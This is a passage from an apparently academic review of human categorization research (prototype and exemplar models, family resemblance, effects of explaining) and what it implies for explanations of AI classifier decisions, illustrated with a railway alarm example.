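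All these results come from matching cards to two standards that differ in every feature and are the prototypes of the family-resemblance groups, so the experimenter has partly defined the groups in advance. The results show that people can use several features, but not that they would have thought of these groups themselves.

### Completing a group

In *Constructing concepts without feedback*, Doan and Vigo (2025) showed people three objects from a group and asked them to choose which of five others belonged next. The objects were, for example, clocks that varied in shape, colour of hands and number of tick marks.

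If a group already has a round clock with white hands and few marks, a square one with black hands and many marks, and a round one with white hands and many marks, people would usually complete it with a square clock with black hands and few marks. Every clock in the group is then either round with white hands or square with black hands. This rule needs both shape and hand colour, and neither is any use alone. In a pilot study, people completed groups of this kind in this way 68 per cent of the time.

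In other trios, each object differed from the same missing object in one feature. Adding the missing object would give the group a prototype. In the pilot study, people added this object only 5 per cent of the time, while 54 per cent of the time they added the object that differed from it in every feature.

So people do use several features without feedback, but not necessarily to build a family resemblance. Doan and Vigo acknowledge that people may be following a simpler strategy of choosing whichever value of each feature has appeared less often, which produces the popular answer in both cases. Someone who does this is evening out the features in a series, and may not be thinking about a category at all.

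Doan and Vigo also describe experiments by Emmanuel Pothos and James Close in which participants could make any number of groups. Participants sometimes sorted by two features, especially when a formal measure of simplicity favoured those groups. Single-feature sorting is therefore partly due to the instruction to make two groups, although removing that instruction did not reduce it in Ahn and Medin's experiment.

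### American and Korean students

Most of the students in these experiments were American or British, so a preference for single features might be cultural. Ara Norenzayan and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2002. In their task, people decided which of two ready-made groups an object belonged to. One group shared a single property with the object, while the other resembled it overall. European Americans tended to give more answers based on the single property than East Asians.

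Later researchers ran six similar experiments and did not find this American preference. In five of them, American undergraduates and online workers consistently chose overall similarity. In the sixth, Korean undergraduates mostly followed the single property when asked to classify the object, and overall similarity when asked which group it was more similar to. The wording made no such difference to the Americans, who relied on similarity more than the Koreans did.

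Culture may still have some influence, and the Korean results show that the wording of a question can matter. But an American habit of using rules cannot explain the results with the cartoon animals if Americans choose similarity in this task. Among other differences between the tasks, Norenzayan's participants did not have to make the groups themselves.

### Making a grouping and judging one

Patterson, Snoddy and Kurtz (2019), in *Family Resemblance in Unsupervised Categorization*, separated the two activities. They made five sets of 12 pictures, showing cards, houses, lamps, pinwheels and robots. Each picture had five features, and each set allowed both a family-resemblance sort and single-feature sorts. In the first experiment, 108 students saw the two kinds of sort side by side for each set and chose the more natural one.

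Each student's score is the number of family-resemblance choices minus the number of single-feature choices, and can range from −5 to +5. The median was +1, or three choices for family resemblance and two for a single feature. That is the smallest preference for family resemblance a student can show, because five choices can't split evenly. Across all the students, the preference was too consistent to attribute to chance.

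In the second experiment, 140 students did both tasks with the same pictures. When they made the groups themselves, 98 per cent of their sorts used one feature and 0.2 per cent had a family resemblance, which the reported counts imply was one sort out of about 600. But when they chose between finished groupings, the median was again +1, whether they did this before or after making their own.

A control experiment with 363 students tested whether students had chosen family resemblance because they had not noticed that one feature divided the pictures perfectly, which would have made the other grouping look random. The experiment added groupings that had no structure. Students clearly preferred the single-feature groupings to these, with a median of +3, so they had noticed the rule. They also preferred family resemblance to the unstructured groupings, with the same median.

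But in the direct comparison between family resemblance and a single feature, the control experiment did not reproduce the earlier preference. The median was still +1, but the scores overall did not differ reliably from zero (p = 0.395). Patterson and colleagues suggest that the additional comparisons, or a request to explain some of the choices, may have made single features more attractive. They also consider whether the earlier preference was a false alarm, but think this less likely because they had found it twice.

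They point out that a family-resemblance grouping did better across all the comparisons combined, but this is weak support because the combined score includes comparisons with unstructured groupings. The safest reading is that people find the two kinds of grouping about equally natural, perhaps with a slight preference for family resemblance. Even an equal split is very far from 98 per cent against 0.2 per cent.

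A likely reason for the gap is that family-resemblance groups are hard to find. Of the 462 ways to divide 12 pictures into two groups of six, five sort these sets by a single feature and one produces the intended family-resemblance groups. To sort by a single feature, people only have to choose the feature and divide the pictures by it. To sort by family resemblance, they have to work out which pictures belong together across all five features, and they have no reason to keep looking once they have an acceptable answer. Sorting therefore measures which grouping people can easily think of, as well as which one they prefer.

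Unlike someone sorting items, a person who receives an explanation of an AI decision does not have to find a way to describe the category, because the designer has already done so. People who sort by one feature might therefore still accept a description that uses several. Patterson and colleagues' experiments do not show that people would understand such a description, because participants chose between groupings but never had to work out where a new picture belonged.

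## Category-learning experiments

In a category-learning experiment, the experimenter decides in advance which items belong together. People see one item at a time, say which category it belongs to, and then find out whether they were right. Someone who tries sorting by a single feature soon discovers whether it works, and has a reason to keep looking if it doesn't. A railway officer who learns how an alarm system behaves by watching what sets it off is in much the same position.

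### Which categories are hard to learn

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the best-known study of this kind in 1961. Their eight objects combined two shapes, two colours and two sizes, and each category contained four objects. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but as Nosofsky and Palmeri explain in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (1996), these form only six types if categories that differ only in which feature has which role are counted as the same.

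| Type | Example of category A | Objects that the best single feature classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 8 of 8 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 of 8 |
| III and V | Squares, except that one square has changed places with a triangle | 6 of 8 |
| IV | At least two of small, square and white | 6 of 8 |
| VI | An odd number of small, square and white | 4 of 8 |

People learned Type I fastest, then Type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equally difficult, and Type VI was the hardest. Type IV is a small family-resemblance category, like the railway's three-out-of-four example. People found it harder to learn than Type I, which has a defining feature.

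Participants also found Type IV harder than Type II, which is surprising because someone who notices only colour gets three quarters of the Type IV objects right but does no better than guessing on Type II. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that Type IV is harder because it requires attention to all three features, whereas Type II requires attention to only two. Exemplar models predict the right order of difficulty if they can learn which features to attend to; otherwise they place Type II too late in the order.

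If this is the reason, the order of difficulty should change when people cannot easily attend to one feature at a time. Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this with eight colours that differed in hue, brightness and saturation, features that blend together in perception. Each of 288 students learned one of the six types. Type I was still the easiest and Type VI the hardest, but Type IV was second easiest and Type II second hardest. An exemplar model reproduced this order, and it fitted best when its attention weights stayed fixed during learning.

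The advantage of Type II also weakens with features that people can tell apart but don't notice immediately. *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005) used squares with small differences in border, texture and markings. Of the students given a single-feature category to learn, 97 per cent reached a perfect score within the time allowed, compared with 44 per cent for Type II and 26 per cent for Type IV. The difference between Types II and IV could be due to chance, and their average accuracy was almost the same (71 and 72 per cent).

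Kurtz also thinks three features are too few for a fair test of family resemblance. Six of the eight objects in Type IV have one feature of the opposite category, so most items are borderline. He ran another experiment with five features. When he left out the borderline items, keeping only those with at least four typical features, people learned the family resemblance category more easily than a Type II category.

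So a category defined by a single feature is easier to learn than one based on family resemblance, whatever the material. How much easier depends on how many features the members of the family-resemblance category share and how easily people can separate those features. The railway's dangerous scenes each have at least three of four signs, which puts them somewhere between Shepard's objects and Kurtz's improved set.

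### Learning the features one at a time

People can learn a family resemblance, but it may take a lot of practice. In one experiment with five features, they needed 440 attempts on average to reach 85 per cent accuracy. Wills, Ellett and colleagues (2020), in *A dimensional summation account of polymorphous category learning*, explain this with the counting process from the free-sorting experiments. They call it dimensional summation, because it adds up separate judgements about each feature. People have to learn which category each feature suggests before they can add up these judgements.

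Learning which features are typical of a category is slow. The pictures in one experiment varied in five ways, such as horizontal or vertical stripes and a yellow or blue background. A picture belonged to category A if it had at least three of the five A features. Horizontal stripes, an A feature, therefore appeared in 11 of the 16 pictures in A, but also in 5 of the 16 in B. A learner who has just seen horizontal stripes in category B cannot tell whether that was typical.

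Wills and colleagues therefore taught some students the features separately. They saw stripes alone, for example, and learned that horizontal always meant A and vertical always meant B. After learning all five features, they moved on to whole pictures. Other students spent the same amount of time practising on whole pictures from the start. The students who had learned the features separately were about 18 percentage points more accurate on the whole pictures, and took nearly two seconds longer over each one. Four further experiments under the same basic conditions found accuracy advantages of 11 to 18 points.

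These experiments also ruled out several other explanations. Mixing the single features together worked just as well as teaching them one at a time, so learning them separately did not explain the advantage. The advantage also remained when a voice gave everyone the correct answer during the first stage, so it did not come from making fewer mistakes. Building up whole pictures on the screen one feature at a time should have made the separate features more obvious, but it did not help.

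Learning the features separately helped only when the lessons were certain. The advantage disappeared when horizontal stripes meant A only 11 times out of 16, as they do in the whole pictures. In the lessons that helped, horizontal stripes always meant A. That rule is false for the whole pictures, and anyone who relied on it alone would be right 69 per cent of the time. But with five such rules, one for each feature, students could choose the category that most of the features indicated.

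This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain a polythetic category in simple terms, as long as the explanation covers all the important features and gets their directions right. In another group, the experimenters secretly reversed three of the five features after the first stage. These students still responded slowly, as if they were trying to count, but they were 19 points less accurate than students who never got the separate lessons.

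Counting features is also easily disrupted, as it was in the sorting experiments. When students had to count even numbers at the same time, those who had learned the features separately lost their whole advantage. Wills and colleagues accept that the students may have been doing something effortful other than counting features. A larger problem, in their view, is that people recognize everyday things much faster than anyone could count features. Thousands of hours of practice might make the process fast, but no experiment of this kind has lasted long enough to find out.

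### Prototypes against remembered examples

A person who counts features behaves like a prototype model with equal weights. Medin and Schaffer had designed an experiment in the 1970s to show that people do something else. MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, set out its items, which were geometric figures that varied in form, size, colour and position:

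- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The prototype of A is 1111, which people did not see during training. The important comparison is between 1110 and 1010. The figure 1110 has every typical A feature that 1010 has, and one more, so a prototype model cannot predict that 1010 is easier than 1110, whatever weights a person gives to the features.

An exemplar model predicts that people will classify 1010 more accurately than 1110. Two other members of A differ from 1010 in only one feature, and no member of B does, whereas 1110 has one such neighbour in A and two in B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, as in the railway calculations, the model puts 1010 in A about 85 per cent of the time and 1110 about 71 per cent. People were also more accurate with 1010.

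Many researchers reused this design, usually with the same outcome. In 2000 the psychologists David Smith and John Paul Minda re-examined 30 sets of results from it. They argued that the exemplar model owed much of its success to the training items, which people classify better than a prototype predicts. People could do this by memorizing some of those items and using a prototype for everything else. Smith and Minda also thought the design favoured memorization. There are only nine figures to learn, and 1010 has as many features of one prototype as of the other, so people have little reason to look for what the members of each category have in common.

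Smith and Minda had already tested categories with a clearer structure in 1998. People learned to sort 14 nonsense words, such as "gafuzi", into two categories. Each word had six letters, and each letter had two possible values, coded as 0 or 1. Each category contained its prototype (000000 or 111111), five words that differed from it in one letter, and one exception that looked like a member of the other category. The word 111101, for example, was in the same category as 000000.

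At first people classified the ordinary words fairly well and got the exceptions wrong. Over 560 attempts they gradually learned the exceptions, and about halfway through they were classifying them correctly more than half the time. A prototype model fitted the early answers better, and an exemplar model fitted the later ones better. Smith and Minda concluded that people begin with prototypes and come to rely on individual items as they learn them.

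But people could give the early answers without using prototypes. If six people each relied on a different letter, they would average 100 per cent correct on the prototypes, 83 per cent on the ordinary words and 17 per cent on the exceptions, much like the early results. Smith and Minda avoided this averaging by fitting the models to each person separately, but the ambiguity remains because a prototype with very uneven weights can still imitate a single-feature rule. RULEX would also predict the shift.

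In 2002, Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki made a different objection, arguing that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how consistently they choose the more likely answer. Smith and Minda's exemplar model lacked the exponent that represents this consistency in many other versions of the model.

Suppose each mismatched letter halves the similarity between two words, so that people hardly distinguish one word from the next. Without the power, an exemplar model classifies the prototypes correctly 84 per cent of the time and the exceptions 42 per cent. With a power of 3, these figures become 99 and 27 per cent, so the model usually misclassifies the exceptions even though it stores only individual words. Nosofsky and Zaki found that an exemplar model with this power could account for all of Smith and Minda's results and predicted people's answers to new items better than prototype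 models did.

Their reply weakens the case that people store prototypes early in learning, but people's behaviour still changes. For a long time they treat the exceptions as ordinary members of the wrong category, and then they stop. On the exemplar account, they store individual items throughout and become better at telling them apart.

### When people already know the rule

Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed in 1991 that remembered examples can affect how people classify things even when they have a rule and don't need the examples. They gave people a rule for sorting imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. People practised on a few animals and then classified new ones.

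Changing one feature can change an animal's category under this rule. A practice animal with long legs, an angular body and no spots is a builder, while an otherwise identical animal with short legs is a digger. People were slower and made more mistakes when a new animal closely resembled a practice animal from the opposite category. They knew the rule was always right, so they could have ignored the resemblance.

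For this reason, an officer who knows the four danger signs and the threshold may still mispredict some alarms, although the discussion of short explanations raised the idea that such an officer could predict them all. A scene with two signs may look almost the same as a memorable scene with three, and the officer may expect an alarm before counting the signs, or instead of counting them.

### Photographs

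Most evidence for exemplar models comes from items with a handful of features that the experimenter chose. Photographs don't come with a list of features, so *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) takes the features from computer vision. About 50 people classified each of 10,000 small, blurry photographs from ten categories, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks, giving 511,400 judgements in total. People agreed about most of the photographs, but sometimes confused dogs with cats, deer with horses, and cars with trucks.

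The researchers described each photograph in five ways, from its raw pixels to the activations in the last layer of a modern image classifier, and used each description as input to prototype and exemplar models. The choice of description affected the predictions much more than the choice of model did. Both kinds of model predicted people's answers well from the activations of networks that had learned to classify labelled photographs, but not from pixels.

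Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, as long as they could adjust the weight of each feature. This was unexpected, because the exemplar model compared every photograph with 1,000 members of each category, while the prototype models compared it with a single average for each category. The best prototype model was 2 percentage points better at predicting people's second most common answer.

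Simulations by Battleday and colleagues suggest why. In a space with few dimensions, the boundary between two categories may be too complicated to capture by comparing an item with each category's average. Hundreds of dimensions provide many more ways to separate the same categories, so a simple boundary is often good enough. Laboratory experiments usually use few dimensions and categories with complicated boundaries, the conditions that most favour exemplars.

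This result calls for caution because the networks that supplied the best descriptions had learned to arrange photographs so that simple boundaries would separate the ten categories, which suits a prototype model. Prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models when the descriptions came from pixels, which had not been arranged this way, but those descriptions predicted human answers so badly that the tie means little. The researchers also could not know which cats and ships people had seen before, so the 1,000 stored photographs were only a substitute for people's actual memories.

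Most of the difficult work lies in determining what makes two cases alike, and it is done before either model is applied. With photographs, the network does it by representing two dogs as similar despite different poses and backgrounds. In the railway experiments on paper, the designer does it by writing down four digits. An explanation that shows an officer a typical dangerous scene, or several remembered ones, leaves the officer to work out how the current scene resembles them.

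### Ordinary forgetting

Smith and Minda's participants saw the same 14 words once per round for 40 rounds. Few things outside a laboratory recur so regularly. The longer ago a word last appeared in the headlines, the less likely it is to appear today, and people's memory for individual things fades at a similar rate. People also tend to remember the gist longer than the details, so it would be strange if they relied more and more on individual examples as time passed.

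*Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics* (Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang, 2024) tested whether the regular schedule was responsible. One group of 60 people learned the 14 words in the usual way. Another 60 saw each word often when it was new and then less and less, roughly as words appear in newspaper headlines.

With the regular schedule, accuracy rose from 62 to 73 per cent, and the exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew, as in the original study. With the realistic schedule, accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent as the words became rarer, and the exemplar model's advantage shrank. The same thing happened in a second experiment when the categories had two or four exceptions. When they had none, the two models fitted about equally well throughout, because memory of individual words wasn't needed to explain any of the results.

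Devraj and colleagues also tested versions of the models with the exponent that Nosofsky and Zaki had wanted, and reached the same conclusions. So the shift towards exemplars is real, but partly caused by the training schedule. An officer who sees a rare type of alarm twice a year will probably not remember the individual scenes as well as a student remembers "gafuzi" after 40 rounds.

### One principle for both patterns

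If the schedule and the structure of the categories can push people towards either prototypes or exemplars, a single way of learning might produce both. MacLellan and colleagues propose that people form groups that let them predict as much as possible about the members' features. Their program, a version of an older system called Cobweb, arranges the items it has processed in a hierarchy, with single items at the bottom and more general groups above them. To classify an item, it combines predictions from every level that fits well. The general groups act as prototypes and the single items as exemplars.

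The program reproduces Medin and Schaffer's result that 1010 is easier than 1110. It also reproduces the results of a 1977 experiment in which people learned from flashcards who belonged to which of two clubs. People were best at classifying the most typical member of each club, even if they had never seen that member's card. Cards they had seen ten times were easier to recognize than cards they had seen once, but no easier to classify.

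Given Smith and Minda's words to classify, the program misclassifies the exceptions at first and learns them later, but the timing depends on a number that the researchers set by hand. If the number is below 0.6, the program gets the exceptions right from the first stage. At 2, it takes about as long as people do to learn them. This shows that one principle can produce both patterns, but it doesn't explain why people make the change when they do.

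In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues started with the environment instead. They asked a language model to write about 10,000 everyday classification problems, such as deciding whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. In most of these problems, a few features mattered much more than the rest and a weighted sum was enough to separate the categories, as in many real data sets. They then trained a neural network to learn new problems of this kind from examples.

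The network had no built-in prototypes, exemplars or rules, but Shepard's six types were difficult for it in the same order as for people. When it categorized Smith and Minda's words, its answers became more like an exemplar model's with practice. A similar network trained on artificial problems did not show this shift. The match with people is incomplete, because a prototype model fit people's early answers better than an exemplar model did, whereas both models fit the network's early answers equally well. Of six models compared on each person's answers to the words, the network best described about a third of the people, the exemplar model about a quarter and a rule model a fifth.

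That spread is typical of the field. More than sixty years of these experiments have established that no single process with fixed settings describes what people do in every task. People use one feature when it works, and they can add up several when they have time and know what each one indicates. They memorize exceptions that recur, and resemblance to an old case can affect them even when they are following a rule. Whether one flexible mechanism produces all of this behavior is still an open question, and fitting models to people's average answers is unlikely to settle it.

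The experiments are less informative about the categories experts use. Their participants usually spend about an hour on items they have never seen, with features that are easy to name and have no reason to go together. Geology students, by contrast, have to learn types of rock whose members vary widely, as *Effects of specific level versus broad level training* points out. They also have to learn which features to look for and what those features indicate. An experienced geologist also knows how the rocks formed, but there is no causal knowledge of this kind to learn about nonsense words.

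Categories that people learn mainly through language, such as "abusive" or "unfair", are even less like the ones in these experiments. People learn them by hearing others use the word, arguing about particular cases and sometimes changing their minds, rather than by seeing hundreds of cases with the correct answer given after each one. They may never find out who was right. Someone who calls a comment abusive can also expect to be asked why, while a student in one of these experiments only has to press the correct button.

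## How people explain category membership

When someone explains why they called a comment abusive, they may be describing how they recognized the abuse, or they may have worked out the reason only after being asked. Several experiments suggest that people explain categories differently from how they use them, and that trying to explain a category can change what a person learns about it. A designer who imitates human explanations may therefore not reproduce human categories.

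### Looking for a rule that covers everything

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 people eight alien robots, four called "glorps" and four called "drents". Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight correctly. Feet sorted all eight, because every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat ones, but this was hard to notice because no two robots had feet of the same shape.

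Each robot appeared on a screen for 50 seconds. Half the participants typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of it. Two more experiments compared explaining with thinking aloud and with studying the robots freely. Afterwards, everyone reported what distinguished the two kinds.

| Task | People | Reported the foot rule | Reported body shape |
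|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining each robot | 75 | 26 | 14 |
| Describing each robot | 75 | 6 | 40 |
| Explaining two of the robots | 120 | 48 | 29 |
| Thinking aloud about two of the robots | 120 | 16 | 39 |
| Explaining all eight together | 60 | 17 | 9 |
| Studying all eight freely | 60 | 8 | 19 |

People who described the robots mentioned feet more often than people who explained them, so they had not overlooked the feet. But they tended to write about triangular or L-shaped feet, whereas the explainers used more general words, such as "pointy". The explainers were more likely to report the rule without exceptions, though no more likely to report a rule of some kind. In the first experiment, they also had worse memory for the robots that fitted the body-shape pattern.

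Williams and Lombrozo propose that an explanation presents something as an instance of a general pattern, and that a pattern covering more cases makes a better explanation. Body shape leaves two robots unexplained, so people trying to explain them have a reason to look for a broader pattern. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* separates thinking of a hypothesis from judging it against the evidence, and finds that explaining helps people think of one. Thinking of the groups was also the difficult part of the sorting experiments, in which people accepted family-resemblance groups but rarely produced them.

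The foot rule is a defining feature, but the experimenters had put it there to be found, so these results don't show that people explain categories by looking for one. A request for an explanation evidently doesn't make people assume that a definition exists. In the third experiment, participants also estimated how likely it was that a single feature would classify every robot. The explainers' average was 38 per cent and the other group's was 42 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

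The robot study also gives some support to Smith and Medin's suspicion that people miss defining features because the features are abstract. In the study, 69 of 75 people described robots for several minutes without reporting a defining feature that was in plain view.

### When the rule has exceptions

In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested what happens when no simple pattern fits every case. They asked 240 people to learn which of ten vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Each vehicle had its own colour, three irrelevant features, and one feature that suggested a cold or a hot climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris". Climate classified all ten vehicles correctly for half the participants but misclassified two for the rest. In the second group, the two exceptions changed from round to round, so the only reliable method was to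 remember the ten colours.

After each answer, participants saw the correct category. Some then had seven seconds to explain it, while others had seven seconds to say whatever they were thinking. All continued until they got a whole round right or had completed 15 rounds. When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52 per cent of the explainers never got a whole round right, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. When it had none, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. In both cases, the explainers learned more about climate and less about the colours.

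The rule "close means dangerous" also correctly classifies eight out of ten railway training scenes. An officer who has to write down a reason after every alarm might therefore take longer to learn that 0111 is dangerous and 1000 is safe. The comparison is imperfect because those two scenes are always the exceptions, so the officer could memorize them.

A second experiment comes closer to the railway in this respect. Another 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality both predicted this, either perfectly or with two exceptions each, and the exceptions were the same individuals throughout. A name and a photograph identified each individual. One group explained each individual's behaviour while studying it, and the other expected to explain it later. Explaining made no clear difference when the patterns were perfect. When the patterns had exceptions,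 the group that explained while studying made more mistakes, especially about the exceptions, and still did so in the fifth and last round. Since both groups expected to give explanations, the extra mistakes probably came from explaining during learning.

With the robots, by contrast, explaining an exception seemed to help. Of the 60 people who explained the two robots that broke the body-shape pattern, 10 still relied on body shape afterwards, compared with 19 of the 60 who explained typical robots. A better rule was available for the robots but not for the vehicles or the donors, where the explainers apparently kept looking for one or kept using the imperfect one.

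A polythetic category lies between these cases. No single feature covers all the dangerous railway scenes, but the rule "at least three of the four signs" does. None of these experiments included such a rule, so they don't show whether explaining would help an officer find it or encourage the officer to settle for judging by similarity.

### Categories that people cannot describe

Explaining can help only with patterns that a person can express. Williams and colleagues had their comparison group talk too, because earlier experiments had found that putting things into words can impair some kinds of category learning.

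The psychologists F. Gregory Ashby and W. Todd Maddox have studied categories that are hard to describe in words. In a typical experiment, people see discs filled with stripes that vary in width and angle. On a graph of width against angle, a diagonal line separates the categories, so a disc belongs to category A if its stripes are wide enough for their angle. This rule is nearly useless as an instruction because width and angle have no common unit. After several hundred attempts with feedback, many people classify the discs well, and their answers follow the diagonal even though they cannot state the rule.

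Ashby and Maddox argue that people learn categories with two systems, which the COVIS model describes formally. One system tests rules that people can put into words, and the other gradually links what people see to a response. Their evidence comes from changes to the task that affect one kind of learning more than the other. Delaying feedback by a few seconds impairs learning more for a diagonal category boundary, which depends on two features together, than for a rule about a single feature. Keeping people's working memory busy produces the reverse pattern.

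Critics doubt that such differences require two systems. Robert Nosofsky and John Kruschke argued that a single exemplar model could produce the working-memory result if the second task disrupted people's ability to focus on the relevant feature. Other researchers have found that some of the differences shrink or disappear when they exclude people who never learned the categories or make the two tasks closer in difficulty.

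*Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a different two-system account, by Vladimir Sloutsky. One system keeps what the members of a category have in common and drops their individual differences. It suits categories such as dogs, whose members share many features, and it needs no feedback. The other system directs attention to the few features that reduce mistakes, and works better for categories whose members share little else.

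Failing to state a rule is weak evidence for a nonverbal system, because someone who classifies a disc by comparing it with remembered discs has no rule to state. That person could accurately report that "it looked like the other ones", yet people seldom seem to offer such reports. In Williams and Lombrozo's first experiment, none of the 150 participants said they had classified new robots by their similarity to the old ones. This may be partly because Williams and Lombrozo asked for the difference between glorps and drents, which encourages people to state a rule.

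### Explaining a photograph

People name ordinary objects so quickly that they may know little about how they do it. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, asked 62 people to name the objects in 160 photographs, including lions, lemons, harps and sofas. The same people then typed explanations of why each photograph deserved its label, while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked around the pictures more widely when explaining than when naming, as the researchers had reported in 2023. How widely a person looked while naming was only weakly correlated with how widely they looked while explaining (0.16, which could be due to chance).

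The instructions account for some of the difference between the tasks. Participants had to imagine explaining the picture to someone who knew nothing about the category, such as a very young child. The sample explanation, for an elephant, mentioned its trunk, a tusk and a big triangular ear. The experimenters reminded participants of this example during practice if they wrote too little. The experiment therefore shows that people can list several features when teaching, but it doesn't show what they would say to a colleague.

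Forty-seven people looked widely across each picture and tended to describe what was visible, such as "black and white stripes". The other 15 concentrated on a smaller area and used more words related in meaning to the label, as "chair" is to "sofa". Two computer vision specialists rated how well each explanation would teach a beginner, from 1 to 7. The wide-looking group's explanations averaged 4.4 and the focused group's 3.7. But when 124 other people guessed the labels from the explanations alone, they were right 53 per cent of the time for the wide-looking group and 63 per cent for the focused group.

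In the conference paper, Qi and colleagues also report that people used more visual words for animals and plants, and more label-related words for man-made things.

A heatmap cannot express the second style because it has no words. It also shows every region at once, whereas people explaining a picture often lead the listener from one detail to the next. Qi and colleagues compared heatmaps for an image classifier with maps of where their participants had looked. The heatmaps matched people's gaze more closely when they were explaining images than when they were classifying them, especially for participants whose gaze ranged widely. The closest matches came from methods that hide parts of the picture and record how the classifier's answer changes.

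Much of this resemblance may arise because the heatmaps and people's gaze both cover the object. An outline of the object matched people's gaze about as well as one standard heatmap method did, and better than another. Only a corrected version of the first method matched gaze clearly better than the outline.

### Short rules and convincing rules

Designers of rule-learning software have often assumed that people prefer short rules. To test this, researchers asked online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada to compare 158 pairs of rules that software had found in data about mushrooms, traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities, and films. The rules in a pair applied to roughly the same number of cases, but one had more conditions. The workers tended to find the longer rule more plausible for mushrooms and cities, and length made no clear difference for traffic deaths and films.

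One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman called Linda, and 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But "feminist bank teller" resembles the description more closely, and people often judge probability by resemblance.

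Some workers might also have misread "and" as "or", as in an invitation to "friends and colleagues", where a guest need not be both. The researchers repeated the comparison with additional questions to screen out people who read the rules this way. The preference for longer rules remained for mushrooms, with a correlation of 0.28 between length and plausibility, but was no longer reliable for cities.

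Short and long rules can also serve different purposes. "It has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but adding its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a better idea of what elephants are like. People who judge a rule's plausibility may be treating it as a description of a typical member, which would fit prototype theory. However, the software applies the rule more strictly, so an elephant without tusks fails the longer one.

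A rule that people find plausible may still be hard to use. In other experiments, people who had to apply larger models were slower and made more mistakes. Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter. Students found larger models easier to understand when the data concerned employment, which they knew something about, but not when it concerned contact lenses. Medical experts have rejected a program's rules for being too short, and preferred a display that showed how every feature counted for or against the diagnosis.

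### Selection and contrast

People's explanations tend to be short partly because they select only a few causes. Tim Miller's review of research on explanation describes another habit that favours short reasons, which is that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a postbox for a red light. A passenger who asks why probably wants to know what made the postbox look like a red light, rather than the car's complete criteria for red lights.

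AI explanations that copy these habits have had mixed results. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 698 people in the United States to imagine one of six situations, such as a refused loan or a delayed journey, and to rank six explanations of the AI's decision. One explanation listed all the causes. Three were contrastive, comparing the person's case with a hypothetical one, a successful applicant's, or the person's own earlier success. The other two described a similar person who had received the same decision.

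The contrastive explanations were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand, and preferences varied with the situation and the person. Ahn and colleagues also cite one experiment in which contrastive explanations improved people's decisions about emotions, and another in which such explanations failed to match people's trust to the AI's trustworthiness. Detailed explanations can improve understanding but can also encourage people to rely on the AI too much.

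The rankings do not show whether participants were reacting to contrast or to selection, because all three contrastive explanations mentioned only a few causes. Someone who ranked them low might have disliked the comparison or wanted the omitted information. The decisions were also imaginary, and a person can like an explanation without being able to predict anything from it.

### Filling in what the speaker leaves out

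The view that people deliberately select the short reasons they give is compatible with all the evidence about categories. On this view, a single feature is a human-like explanation even if it misdescribes categorization, and people should be able to handle such an explanation from a machine as they do from each other.

Colleagues understand a partial reason because they fill in the rest from what they already know. Suppose two officers both judge scenes by the three-out-of-four rule, and one says of 1011 that the person was too close. The other officer can already classify all sixteen combinations correctly, so they won't conclude that closeness is enough. They learn only which feature the first officer thought worth mentioning. A newcomer can't learn the category from the same words, and may take closeness as the rule.

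The photograph experiments are loosely consistent with this reply. Words such as "chair" helped people who already knew what sofas were to guess the label. The specialists thought visual descriptions would be better for beginners, but no beginners took part. A direct test would give a one-feature reason to both listeners who share the speaker's category and listeners who don't, and then ask them to classify new cases.

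People who use an AI system may be worse off than the newcomer, because they may think they share its category when they don't. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) argues that people expect AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that people tend to assume an AI reaches decisions as they do. Suppose the railway's classifier has learned to respond mainly to the scenery, and the screen shows "person close to the rails". An experienced officer will fill in posture, movement and everything else that makes closeness dangerous. This is a sensible account of the officer's own category, but the officer will attribute it to the classifier.

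The defence is sound when the system's category matches the officer's, for example because the system has learned successfully from the officer's own judgements. The officer then fills the gaps in a short reason correctly, so its shortness does little harm. But the match is likely to be worst where the system makes mistakes that no person would make, and an officer who completes the reason from experience will miss those mistakes.

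People can also explain a category differently when the listener lacks it. When participants in the photograph experiments were asked to imagine a young child as the listener, they described visible details that the child could look for. A designer who wants human-like explanations could imitate how people talk to beginners rather than colleagues.

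## Experiments with people judging AI classifiers

Most participants in experiments on AI explanations are beginners. They look at a classifier's decisions, with or without an explanation, and then do one of three tasks that measure different things: rating the classifier, predicting its next decision or judging whether a decision was right.

### Five pictures with the same background

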